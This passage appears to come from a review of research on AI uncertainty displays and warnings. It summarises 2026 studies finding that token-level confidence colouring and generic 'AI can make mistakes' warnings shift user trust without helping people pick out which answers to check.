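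Another approach is to mark the doubtful parts of an answer. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a tool for auditing models, colours each token by its probability, with dark green for 0.8 and above. Its developers expect auditors without technical training to be able to see when a model is guessing. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), however, marking uncertainty token by token made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding its errors. When the display instead showed uncertainty about the relations in an answer, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less, apparently because they used the display in place of checking.

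A general warning attached to every answer can correct a user's average level of trust, but like a constant 70% confidence, it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested general warnings on 500 people who were considering whether to use language models for health questions. The warnings lowered trust, particularly when they described health risks, but didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they didn't feel better able to decide either.
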